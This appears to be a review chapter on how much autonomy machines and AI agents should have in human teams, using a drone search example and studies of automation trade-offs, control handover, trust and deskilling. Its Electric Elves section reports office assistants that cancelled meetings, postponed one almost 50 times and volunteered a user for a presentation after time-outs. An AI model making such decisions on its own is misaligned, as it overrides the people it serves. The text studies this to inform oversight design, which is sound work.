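Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the researchers worked with ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, and treated any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie. They calculated Kendall's tau, which compares the two rankings for each pair of conditions. Three conditions make three pairs. If more automation goes with a higher result in two of them and a lower result in the third, tau is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. Tau ranges from −1, when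 one ranking is the reverse of the other, to 1, when they match perfectly.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | With more automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | Better |
| Performance by hand after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 | Worse |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | Lower |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Poorer |

The gain in routine performance is the best supported of these results. The loss after a failure was significant (p = 0.03), but the effect on situation awareness only just reached the usual 5% threshold, and the effect on workload just missed it. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which make the threshold easier to reach. The experiments disagreed too, and two of the 12 that measured workload found a strong *increase* with more automation.

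The losses grew when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The researchers suggest that people who choose the actions themselves stay aware of the situation and can carry on when the machine stops. The search team's program would make the same move if it went from forecasting when drone 2 must leave to proposing or ordering the recall.

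This is the most useful finding for a designer, but it came from searching the data for possible explanations of the pattern. The −0.90 also comes from at most four experiments, since two of the six supplied no result for performance after a failure.

Endsley and Kiris had suggested in 1995 that a medium level of automation would give most of the benefit at little cost. The meta-analysis supports no such optimum. Each step up brought some gain in routine work and some added risk after a failure, so the right level depends on how often failures occur and how much they cost. If the machine fails in a fraction *p* of cases, more automation pays when

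extra loss per failure / gain per routine case < (1 − *p*)/*p*

With one failure in 100 cases, the right-hand side is 99. Suppose a program that recalls drones automatically saves the operator ten seconds each time it works. The program is worth having unless each failure causes at least 990 seconds, or about 16 minutes, more delay than it would with less automation. Losing sight of an injured walker could easily cause a longer delay than that, but flying a strip twice would not.

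Rank correlations can't provide the figures for such a calculation. A tau of −0.34 shows that performance after a failure tends to get worse as automation increases, but the difference could be two seconds or two minutes. A designer has to measure the difference on the specific system.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear control room

Only four of the 18 experiments used people other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning looked at these four separately in 2018 and saw little sign of a trade-off. Routine performance improved with more automation in one, got worse in another, and showed no difference in the other two. The average tau for the four is about 0.05, compared with 0.51 for all the experiments that measured routine performance. The three that measured situation awareness found no effect. But "no effect" here means only that a difference was not significant, and some of the experiments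 were tiny. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a failure.

Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts came from long experience with control rooms. Their slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), list automation studies that began in 1997. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they tested the lumberjack predictions directly. Licensed operating crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator, either manually or with one of three degrees of support from a computerised procedure system. Situation awareness *rose* with the degree of automation. The expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

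Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in the same journal issue with *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Their most important objection is that a valve in the simulated plant failed to close while the procedure system kept working, whereas the lumberjack effect is about losing the automation itself. A crew with a good procedure system may well handle a stuck valve better than a crew without one, and that would not conflict with the meta-analysis.

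The same difference would arise in the search. If a drone's motor fails, a program that is still running can help the operator rearrange the fleet, and the more it does, the better. If the program crashes, the operator who relied on it most has the most work to take over. Real accidents include both kinds of failure, so the control-room result is useful to designers, although it covers only one of them.

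The measure of awareness is also open to doubt. After each scenario, the crews rated how important various plant readings were. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Good general knowledge of the plant would also raise the score. In laboratory studies, researchers usually ask for current values during the task instead.

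With only eight crews, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss. In a simple comparison of two conditions, eight crews give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference only if it is larger than about 1.15 times the standard deviation of each crew's difference between the conditions. Every scenario also involved a valve that stayed open, so the crews may have been expecting that fault by the second or third scenario. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show the other half of the trade-off.

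In contrast to the awareness scores, the crews reported more problems with being out of the loop, meaning cut off from what the automation is doing, as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these reports little weight because the performance measures showed no effect. Wickens and colleagues think the reports deserved more, which is reasonable, since experienced operators may sense a risk that a few scripted scenarios do not reveal. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and stood by their sceptical conclusion for complex work.

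It is still unclear whether the lumberjack effect holds for trained crews, because the meta-analysis does not establish it for them and the control-room experiment does not refute it. Expertise could plausibly weaken the effect, because licensed operators know the plant well, practise for failures and work in groups whose members can check one another. Researchers could test this by returning to the simulator and having the procedure system itself stop, or recommend a wrong step, once per crew and without warning.

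Findings from ordinary users of partly automated cars are also mixed. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some earlier studies found workload at an unsuitable level, while others found it similar to that of manual driving. Some studies also recorded a marked increase in glances away from the road.

### How far the evidence reaches AI agents

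Most of the evidence for the trade-off comes from experiments published by about 2014, in which students learned a simulated task in a short time and worked with automation that followed fixed rules. Workload and awareness also fell in the block-collecting game at Delft, but the agent made no mistakes in its assigned tasks, so the experiment could not test what happens after a failure.

O'Neill and colleagues' review of 76 studies is more closely related to human-autonomy teaming, but they counted a machine as autonomous only if it reached level 5 or higher on the ten-level scale. They called levels 5 and 6 partial autonomy and levels 7 to 10 high autonomy. The review therefore excludes programs that only analyse information or suggest actions, so it cannot be used to test whether losses grow when a machine goes from informing people to choosing for them.

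None of the experiments in the meta-analysis or the control-room study used an agent built on a language model, and Feng and colleagues propose their five levels as a framework without testing them in an experiment on users. The trade-off may well have the same direction for language-model agents, since Bainbridge's argument depends on people's attention and skill and hardly at all on how the machine works inside, but the size of the effect could differ greatly.

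One reason is that these agents fail differently. In the laboratory, "failure" usually meant that the automation stopped and the person had to resume the task by hand. An agent that has spent an hour on a report is more likely to hand over something complete and well written that uses the wrong dataset. Without a stoppage, the user has no signal to take over, and finding the mistake may take longer than doing that part of the work would have.

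Approval is a weak defence against such errors if people give it without looking. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of level 4, along with the agent's difficulty in recognising which actions are consequential enough to need approval. An agent that asks before every important step is meant to keep the person in charge of selecting actions, the stage at which the meta-analysis found that human involvement mattered most. But if the user approves everything within a second, the agent is in practice at level 7 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the machine acts and then informs the person.

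## When should control pass between person and machine during a task?

The best level of autonomy can change partway through a task. *Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle* (2022) reports a driving simulator study in which researchers varied the steering gain, meaning how strongly the car responds to a turn of the wheel. On straight roads, drivers found a high gain more effortful than a low one and kept to their lane less well with it. In curves the opposite was true, so neither fixed setting suited the whole route.

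Changing the machine's level of autonomy takes effort, because somebody has to notice the need, make the change and get used to the new arrangement. Researchers have worked out rules for weighing this effort against the benefits. The rules are useful for planning, but they leave out much of what happens to a person who suddenly has to take over.

### Adaptive and adaptable autonomy

Autonomy is adaptive if the machine changes the level of autonomy during operation, and adaptable if a person changes it. The search program would be adaptive if it began to order closer looks by itself whenever the operator fell behind on the video, and adaptable if the operator had to press a button to allow this.

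In a mixed-initiative system, either the person or the machine can change who has control. *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (2023) describes a robot that an operator can drive with a joystick or send to a point on a map, leaving the robot to find its own way. Under "human-initiative" control, only the operator can switch between these two modes, but under mixed-initiative control the robot's software can switch too.

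A machine that changes its own level needs a trigger. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) classify adaptive systems by what they change and by what prompts the change. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (2007) lists critical events, performance, physiological measurements, models of the operator, and combinations of these. In the search team, each could prompt the program to start ordering closer looks by itself:

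| Trigger | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The operator takes direct command of a drone | Covers only the events that designers listed |
| Measured workload | A sensor on the operator indicates overload | The signal is an indirect sign of workload |
| Performance | More than ten video clips are waiting | The work has already fallen behind |
| Model prediction | A model forecasts that ten clips will be waiting in five minutes | The forecast may be wrong |

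Researchers have used elaborate equipment to try all of these except the simplest. *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (2016) used electrical signals from the brain to switch automation in a realistic air traffic control task. *Towards Mixed-Initiative Human–Robot Interaction* (2020) looked for physiological and behavioural signs that predict how well a mission will go, so that a system could choose the level likely to produce the better result. It compared only two levels.

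A trigger can change the level of automation directly or leave that decision to the operator. *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* (2024) describes test software that can do either. When the operator performs poorly, the software can have the automation take over a subtask or prompt the operator to switch the automation on.

### Who should decide?

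*Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019) tested software that monitored how well an operator and a robot were doing together and switched between manual driving and autonomy. Teams did better on the main task when the software made the switches, alone or alongside the operator, than when the operator made them all. Time spent in autonomy did not differ significantly between the three arrangements, so the advantage probably came from better timing. But the experiment covered only one task with two modes, and the software may time switches badly in other settings.

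*Teaming with Technology*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found that adaptive automation reliably lowered workload and moderately improved performance. Trust held up better when the person's state or an event triggered a change in automation, the system made the change visible, and the person could quickly reverse it. Changes triggered by performance could do harm if badly timed or hard to understand.

Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, argue for leaving the decision to the person. They propose that people delegate to machines much as supervisors delegate to staff, which they argue can improve awareness, balance workload and raise performance. Their model is a sports team's playbook, in which a short call stands for a plan that everyone already knows. The search operator could call "watch the patch" and leave the details to the program,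 or also specify which drone to use and how low it may fly.

An operator can delegate a task by calling a "play" only if the operator and the program divide the task into the same subtasks. The permissions attached to each call then set the level of autonomy, so the whole machine doesn't need a single level. Miller and Parasuraman describe a prototype for planning drone missions, and Gloria Calhoun and colleagues at the US Air Force Research Laboratory have developed similar plays for operators who direct several uncrewed vehicles.

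Kohn and de Visser object that busy operators cannot always adjust the system themselves. An operator with three urgent video feeds would benefit most from delegating but has the least time to do it. People may also choose badly even when they have time. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues let operators choose how much a decision aid explained about its advice on uncrewed vehicles. Having this choice did not help operators use the advice more accurately than a fixed setting did. The experiment varied information, not autonomy, so it is only indirect evidence about delegation.

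A designer can meet much of Kohn and de Visser's objection by letting the operator delegate in advance. Before the search, the operator might tell the program to order closer looks on its own when more than ten clips are waiting, and to stop when fewer than five remain. The program then handles the timing, but the operator has already decided what it may do.

### Why one handover was not enough

A rule for passing control also has to cover what happens if the person asked to make a decision does not respond. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, learned this from Electric Elves, an office system at the University of Southern California. Each member of a research group had a software assistant named Friday that could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user for presentations.

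Friday often could not determine whether its user would reach a meeting on time. The user usually knew, but questions were disruptive and the user might not see them. The first version learned from each user's earlier answers which decisions to make itself and which to leave to the user. After asking the user, it waited indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues sat in the meeting room not knowing whether to begin.

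The designers then added a time limit. If the user had not answered in five minutes, Friday decided by itself. This helped, but when the system ran around the clock it produced some dramatic failures:

- One assistant cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had over-generalised from its training examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit ran out.
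- A third postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's assistant volunteered Tambe for an unwanted presentation, again after a time-out.

The five-minute limit applied wherever the user was. Users took five minutes on average to answer at their workstations and about an hour on a handheld device. If the chance of an answer is the same in every minute, as Scerri and colleagues assume in their calculations, about 63% of answers from a workstation arrive within five minutes, but only 8% of those from a handheld do. So when users were away from their desks, the decision nearly always went back to Friday, which had no more information than before.

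### Ranking sequences of transfers

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single handover with a transfer-of-control strategy, a sequence of steps planned in advance. A machine might ask the person for a decision, wait two minutes, and then decide by itself. The sequence can also include a change to the team's plans that allows more time for the decision, such as postponing a meeting.

Each sequence has an expected utility, the average of its possible results weighted by their probabilities:

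expected utility = ∫ P(t) × [Q(t) − W(t)] dt

P(t) is the probability density of a decision at time t, Q(t) is the expected quality of a decision by whoever has control then, and W(t) is the cost of waiting until then. Any change of plan adds a cost but lowers later waiting costs.

Suppose drone 2 is running low on power over the warm patch, and somebody must choose another drone to leave its strip and replace it. The operator knows which strips matter most, so the operator's decision is worth 10 points and the program's is worth 6. In each minute, the operator has a 50% chance of answering. Waiting deducts a total of 1 point after one minute, 2 after two and 6 after three. From the fourth minute the total deduction is 30, because drone 2 can no longer get home.

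| Sequence | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Program decides at once | 6.0 |
| Ask the operator and wait indefinitely | 4.5 |
| Ask, wait one minute, then program decides | 7.0 |
| Ask, wait two minutes, then program decides | 7.5 |
| Ask, wait three minutes, then program decides | 7.0 |

If the program waits two minutes, the operator answers in the first minute half the time (10 − 1 = 9 points) and in the second minute a quarter of the time (10 − 2 = 8 points). The program decides the remaining quarter of the time (6 − 2 = 4 points). The average is (0.5 × 9) + (0.25 × 8) + (0.25 × 4) = 7.5 points.

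Waiting a second minute is worthwhile because it loses 1 point for a 50% chance of gaining 4. Waiting a third loses 4 points for the same chance. After two minutes, the program could also gain time by choosing a landing place two minutes closer to the patch. If this choice loses 1 point and sets the waiting penalties back by two minutes, asking for two more minutes raises the expected utility to about 7.6.

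These results depend on the operator's situation. If the operator is flying drone 3 by hand and has only a 10% chance of answering in any minute, asking for one minute is worth 5.4, so the program should decide at once.

Scerri and colleagues prove that no single sequence for passing control is best in every setting. A machine should take a decision back if the expected harm from waiting longer outweighs the benefit of the person's judgement. But if that harm grows at a steady rate and the chance of an answer stays the same, a machine that was right to ask should keep waiting, because the trade-off doesn't change. They also found that extra time helps most when the chance of an answer is moderate, since a person who is very likely to answer doesn't need it and one who is very unlikely to answer won't use it.

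In randomly generated teams, the best sequence contained more than one transfer in 70% of cases. This figure comes from calculations in which the machine could always answer instantly but had the poorest judgement in the team. Those assumptions favour asking others first and having the machine take over later.

### Seven months with the office assistants

The next version of Friday chose its sequences with a Markov decision process, a standard method for planning actions whose results are uncertain. It took into account the user's location, the harm a wrong cancellation would do and the annoyance of repeated postponements, and it could not postpone a meeting a fourth time.

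Ten people used the system heavily from June to December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, Friday made at least half of the postponements on its own. It did not repeat any of the four failures, and its remaining mistakes were typically small, such as asking a few minutes earlier than necessary.

Seven months of daily work is better evidence than a short laboratory task, but the users belonged to the designers' own organisation, and nobody compared the new version with a simpler repair. A longer time limit for absent users and a cap on postponements might have prevented some of the same failures. The designers found that the decision about when to stop taking offers for a presentation hardly varied from week to week. They replaced the planning software for that decision with three lines of code that always followed the same sequence, and in tests on past records the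 closing times differed by only a few hours.

Users also wanted some control over the transfers. They could forbid particular actions, and some stopped Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime. Others began arriving a minute or two early so that Friday would not classify them as late and postpone the meeting.

Designers of current AI agents face a similar problem. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a personal assistant that may reasonably move a routine appointment but should not cancel an important meeting by itself. The paper recommends transfer-of-control strategies that also consider whether the agent can undo an action, what permissions it has and whether a person is available.

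Mirsky and colleagues warn that repeated requests for approval become a burden, and that passing a decision to a person does not help if the person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it. In the drone example, the operator's decision is worth 10 only if the operator knows the strips. If the operator has just come on shift, the decision might be worth 5, which is less than the program's own decision, so there would be no reason to pass it to the operator.

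### A switching rule from a table of costs

Friday's sequences end once somebody has made the decision. When a person and a machine share the flying of a drone, the question of who should have control comes up again at every moment. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, derive a rule for this case. They assume that only one side has control at a time and that both want to minimise the same total cost. (An earlier version, which Banik and Hovakimyan (2025) presented in *Flip Co-op*, also allows for goals that differ somewhat.)

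Suppose the machine has control, and define four quantities:

- D is the expected saving from then on if the person has control instead.
- h is the person's cost of switching, such as the effort of turning their attention to the drone.
- a is the machine's cost of switching.
- p is the chance that an override takes effect.

The team can leave the machine in control, the person can try to override it, or both can agree to a handover. Measured against the future cost under human control, the costs are:

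| Choice | Cost |
|---|---|
| Keep the machine in control | D |
| Person tries to override | h + (1 − p)D |
| Agreed handover | h + a |

An override attempt costs h whether or not it works, and with probability 1 − p the team is still left with the cost D. A handover always works but costs both sides something. (The machine could also offer control to a person who doesn't take it, but this costs D + a and is never better than keeping control.)

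Comparing the choices in pairs gives three thresholds:

- Overriding is cheaper than keeping when D > h/p.
- Overriding is cheaper than a handover when D < a/(1 − p).
- A handover is cheaper than keeping when D > h + a.

Overriding can have the lowest penalty of the three options only if h/p < a/(1 − p), which simplifies to p > h/(h + a). Banik and Hovakimyan set h = 0.3 and a = 0.2 in their simulation, so p must be above 0.6.

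| Saving D | Keep | Override, p = 0.7 | Override, p = 0.3 | Handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | **0.30** | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | **0.44** | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.86 | **0.50** |

With p = 0.7, the machine should keep control until D reaches about 0.43, the person should override between 0.43 and 0.67, and the two should arrange a handover above 0.67. With p = 0.3, overriding is never the best option. The machine should keep control until D reaches 0.5 and then hand over, so it should keep control in the middle row.

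The printed theorem differs from this comparison when p is below h/(h + a). Under the theorem, the machine stays in control until D reaches h/p, which is 1.0 when p = 0.3. At D = 0.8, the team would accept a cost of 0.8 when a handover would cost 0.5. The error comes from the proof in a companion paper, *Flip-Team*. There, Banik and Hovakimyan (2026) compare leaving the machine in control with overriding it, and overriding it with a handover, but they never compare leaving it in control with a handover. A designer can avoid the problem by calculating all three costs and choosing the option with the lowest.

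The two papers also define p differently. *Flip-Team* defines it as the chance that an attempted override succeeds, which fits the table, while the other paper defines it as the likelihood that the person intervenes. Under the second definition, the person would incur h only when they intervened, so the middle cost would be ph + (1 − p)D. This is less than D whenever D > h, whatever the value of p.

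Banik and Hovakimyan suggest that a designer estimate p by counting how often the person intervenes, but the rule's thresholds depend on the share of attempts that succeed. An operator who rarely intervenes because the program flies well would get a low p, even if every attempt succeeded.

### What the simulation adds

Banik and Hovakimyan tested the rule on a simulated drone that had to descend to a set height. A second program stood in for the human, correcting errors faster than the machine but at a higher cost. They set p to 0.3 at the start, 0.7 in the middle and 0.4 at the end, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs.

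| Who had control | Average cost | Switches | Time under "human" control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever the switching rule chose | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |
| "Human" throughout | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Machine throughout | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| "Human" whenever the error was above 1.0 | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |

The rule's cost was 6% lower than that of constant control by the simulated human and 11% lower than that of constant machine control. In their conclusion, Banik and Hovakimyan claim reductions of 35% and 47%, which do not match their own table. They also describe the simulated human as trying to override in the early phase, when p was 0.3 and overriding could not have been the lowest-cost choice. A corrected rule might therefore do better than 40.5.

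They attribute the error threshold's poor result to unnecessary switching, but the threshold switched about half as often as their own rule. Its switches may have come at bad times, or 1.0 may have been a bad threshold. They report no other value, so the result does not show that simple thresholds work badly in general.

In *Flip-Team*, the switching rule was only about 1% better than constant "human" control at keeping a simulated car in its lane, and 19% better than constant machine control, as measured by worst-case cost. When one side is better nearly all the time, switching adds little benefit over leaving that side in control throughout.

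### Repeated switching

Passing control back and forth can waste a lot of a team's effort, and the switching costs in Banik and Hovakimyan's rule discourage it. When the person has control, handing it back also costs h + a, so it is worthwhile only if the machine's cost would be lower by more than 0.5. With p = 0.7, control passes to the person when D rises above 0.43 and returns to the machine only when D falls below −0.5. Between those values, control does not change.

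The simulation had no such gap because control passed in both directions at an error threshold of 1.0. Control of a drone whose error fluctuated around 1.0 could switch every few moments. A designer who prefers simple thresholds should add a gap between them (hysteresis), as in the operator's instruction to start at ten waiting clips and stop at five.

Planning ahead also helps. The assistant that postponed a meeting almost 50 times made a defensible choice each time, since another five-minute delay did little harm. Scerri and colleagues point out that one longer postponement would have been less disruptive than the whole series, but a machine can identify that option only by comparing sequences of actions. An agent that asks for approval before each of 20 similar steps has the same fault, and could ask once for all 20.

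### Delay and readiness to take over

The simulated descent lasted 30 steps of a tenth of a second, so the rule switched control almost twice in three seconds. That may be reasonable for two programs, but a person could hardly look at the display in that time. If an operator needs 30 seconds to check the map and find the right video, a drone flying at 10 metres per second covers 300 metres before the operator is ready. Even an accurate trigger would act too late if it waited for performance to fall, so the program would have to forecast D at least 30 seconds ahead and begin the handover then.

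The cost table also leaves out the loss of awareness that Bainbridge described in people who monitor machines. In the table, a handover costs h + a and always works, even if the operator has not looked at the drone for an hour. But a low p may be a sign that the operator is distracted or tired, in which case even an agreed handover is risky.

A designer can add the missing penalty for handing control to an unprepared operator. If the operator's first minute of flying adds 0.4, the total penalty for a handover rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and at p = 0.3 the machine should keep control until D reaches 0.9. The added penalty depends on the person and the moment, so researchers would have to measure it by interrupting real operators at different points in a task and recording how well they fly.

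One common use of adaptive autonomy gives control to the person least ready to take it. *Adaptive automation* (2018), a study of distracted driving, describes a system that detects when a person is inattentive and hands them some or all of the control to re-engage them. It would be safer to give an inattentive search operator a small job first, such as judging one clip, while the program keeps flying.

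The program can also check that the operator is ready before handing over control. It might ask the operator to confirm which drone they are taking over and how much battery it has left, and keep flying the drone until they answer correctly. If the operator doesn't answer, the program needs a fallback that depends on neither the operator's attention nor its own assessment, which may be wrong. For example, it could climb to a safe altitude and fly the drone home while there is still enough battery.

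## How should a machine's autonomy change as the team gains experience?

After six months, the operator knows how the fleet-control program tends to behave, its developers have updated it twice, and searches that began on dry summer paths now take place in winter fog. Some of these changes may justify giving the program more autonomy, and others less. The operator may have learned when to doubt the program, or may have stopped checking it. The new version may be better overall but worse at something the old one did well.

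A common proposal is to raise a machine's autonomy once it has a good record. This is reasonable for frequent actions whose mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice, as long as neither the machine nor the work has changed much. For rare or irreversible actions, a team is unlikely ever to collect enough of a record to justify more autonomy.

### Trust that matches the machine

In 2004, the engineers John Lee and Katrina See defined trust as a person's attitude that a machine will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Otherwise, people may rely on the machine when they shouldn't or miss out on its help. Mirsky and colleagues therefore describe the aim as appropriate reliance rather than maximum acceptance.

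Lee and See also asked how specific trust is. If the program errs mainly in fog, an operator who trusts it equally in all weather will check too much on clear days and too little on foggy ones.

An error should lower an operator's trust in a program less after a long record of success than after a short one. If the operator initially treats every success rate as equally likely, the best estimate of the program's rate after some trials is (successes + 1)/(trials + 2). After 20 successes, one error lowers the estimate from 95% to 91%. After only three, it lowers the estimate from 80% to 67%. An error should matter more, even after a long record, if it reveals a kind of situation in which the program fails. For example, an error in fog should greatly reduce trust in the program in fog, but only slightly reduce trust in it in clear weather.

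People often react more sharply than this. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes tended to avoid it, even when it forecast better than a person. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, expect people to lose trust in language-model agents abruptly, because they take fluent writing as a sign of competence until they notice an invented fact. Trust grows more slowly over a run of successes, as each uneventful recall gives the operator less reason to look closely at the next.

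### Are people and AI better together?

Calibration matters because a person usually makes the final decision after seeing the AI's output. This was true of more than 95% of the systems covered in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). It drew 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. To be included, an experiment had to measure the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The effects below are in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*).

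| Combination of person and AI, compared with | Average effect |
|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, in tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, in tasks of creating content | +0.19 |
| The better of the two, where that was the person | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The gain for creative tasks is based on only 34 effect sizes and was not significantly different from zero, though it was significantly different from the loss for decisions.

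Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate the last two rows. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to accept the AI's answer.

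These results don't justify removing the person wherever the machine scores higher. They varied so much between experiments that the average predicts little about any one team. The analysis also excludes work that neither side can do alone. That includes much of the search, because the operator cannot fly three drones at once and only the operator can decide which valley matters most.

### Little chance to learn

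Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suggest that the average may also be poor because participants had little chance to learn. They went back to all 74 papers and recorded what chances there were. In the typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in a single session, without practice, and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions that gave such feedback, and these supplied 98 of the 370 effect sizes.

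The researchers then compared conditions with and without feedback using a Bayesian meta-regression, which estimates how results vary with the features of a study. The table shows the average effect of teaming relative to the person or machine alone, whichever did better, and the range that has a 95% probability of containing that effect.

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
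| Conditions in which the AI explained its answers | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Across all conditions, there is tentative evidence that feedback goes with better results. The evidence is stronger where the AI gave explanations, with an estimated difference of 0.60 (0 to 0.94). This is plausible because people can use an explanation to guess when the AI might be wrong, and feedback lets them check that guess. Without feedback, a persuasive explanation may make a wrong answer easier to accept.

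But the positive figure for explanations with feedback is based on only 24 effect sizes. The other 74 effect sizes with feedback came from conditions without explanations, where the analysis found no sign that feedback made a difference. None of the studies varied feedback within an experiment, so those that provided it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked for this by adding each of the original meta-analysis's other factors in turn, and the direction of the results did not change. They still describe their findings as correlational and call for experiments that vary the opportunity to learn.

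Outside the laboratory, operators may never get feedback. An operator who dismisses a warm spot on the video seldom finds out whether it was the walker. A crew could create feedback by hiding heated dummies during exercises and showing the operator afterwards which ones the program, the operator or both missed. This would also help the operator learn the pattern of the program's errors.

### Does the person's skill fade?

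If people do worse without the machine after months of using it, raising its autonomy makes them less able to take over from it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot growths. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

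The share of examinations that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of such a loss. It warns that the doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, and that changes in the patients, seasonal effects or longer-term trends could explain the fall. Patients examined without AI after it became available may also have differed from those examined before.

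In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use. They counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
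| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point, so the trial found neither a loss of skill nor a lasting gain. This weakens the case from Poland but does not refute it, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors allows a fall from 28% to about 23%, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

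An individual would be very unlikely to notice such a loss. Researchers need about 820 examinations in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, and the Polish doctors averaged only 76 each across both periods. A search operator would have the same problem, so a service should pool results across its crews. It could have operators judge some of the training clips without the program's markings, which would both measure and maintain their skill.

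### What experienced users do

Most of what researchers know about supervision comes from sessions of a few hours. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) instead uses data from months of ordinary work with Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and running software. By default, the agent asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval.

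People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is a stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

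The interpretation is plausible, but the data do not show that the new method catches as many mistakes. Users also interrupted because the agent was slow or because they already had what they needed. The curves may also partly compare different people. The approval data cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the figures appeared in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start.

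Full automatic approval also extends an agent's autonomy beyond the tasks it has done well. A user who turns it on after watching the agent run tests safely a hundred times lets the agent delete files without asking.

### Raising autonomy one kind of action at a time

Recent proposals for software agents tie autonomy to the kind of action instead. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends widening an agent's authority one step at a time within a single class of action. Restarting a service is usually easy to undo, but changing a system's passwords may lock out the people who would have to repair it. Hundreds of clean restarts are therefore no evidence that an agent can be trusted with passwords. Some irreversible actions always need a person's approval, however good the agent's record.

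In the search, as the team gains experience, the program might be allowed to order closer looks over open moorland without asking, but it would still have to ask near power lines. It would always have to ask before leaving the agreed area, because it could meet other aircraft outside.

In *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*, Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues (2026) add that the team should decide these permissions together, write them down and keep a revision history, rather than leave them to personal habit. In their invented example, an agent works alone when it applies routine updates to other people's code, has its work reviewed at the end when it builds ordinary features, and needs an approved plan before it changes the login system. After a quarter without incident, the team reviews these settings and loosens control over the updates, but keeps the rule for the login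 system, where two changes had raised serious questions.

A team should log approvals, what people changed, which proposals they rejected or left unanswered, and what happened afterwards. Jarmak describes a reviewer who approves every database query, but only after correcting its dates or its target. The approval rate is 100%, yet the agent would repeat the error every time it worked alone.

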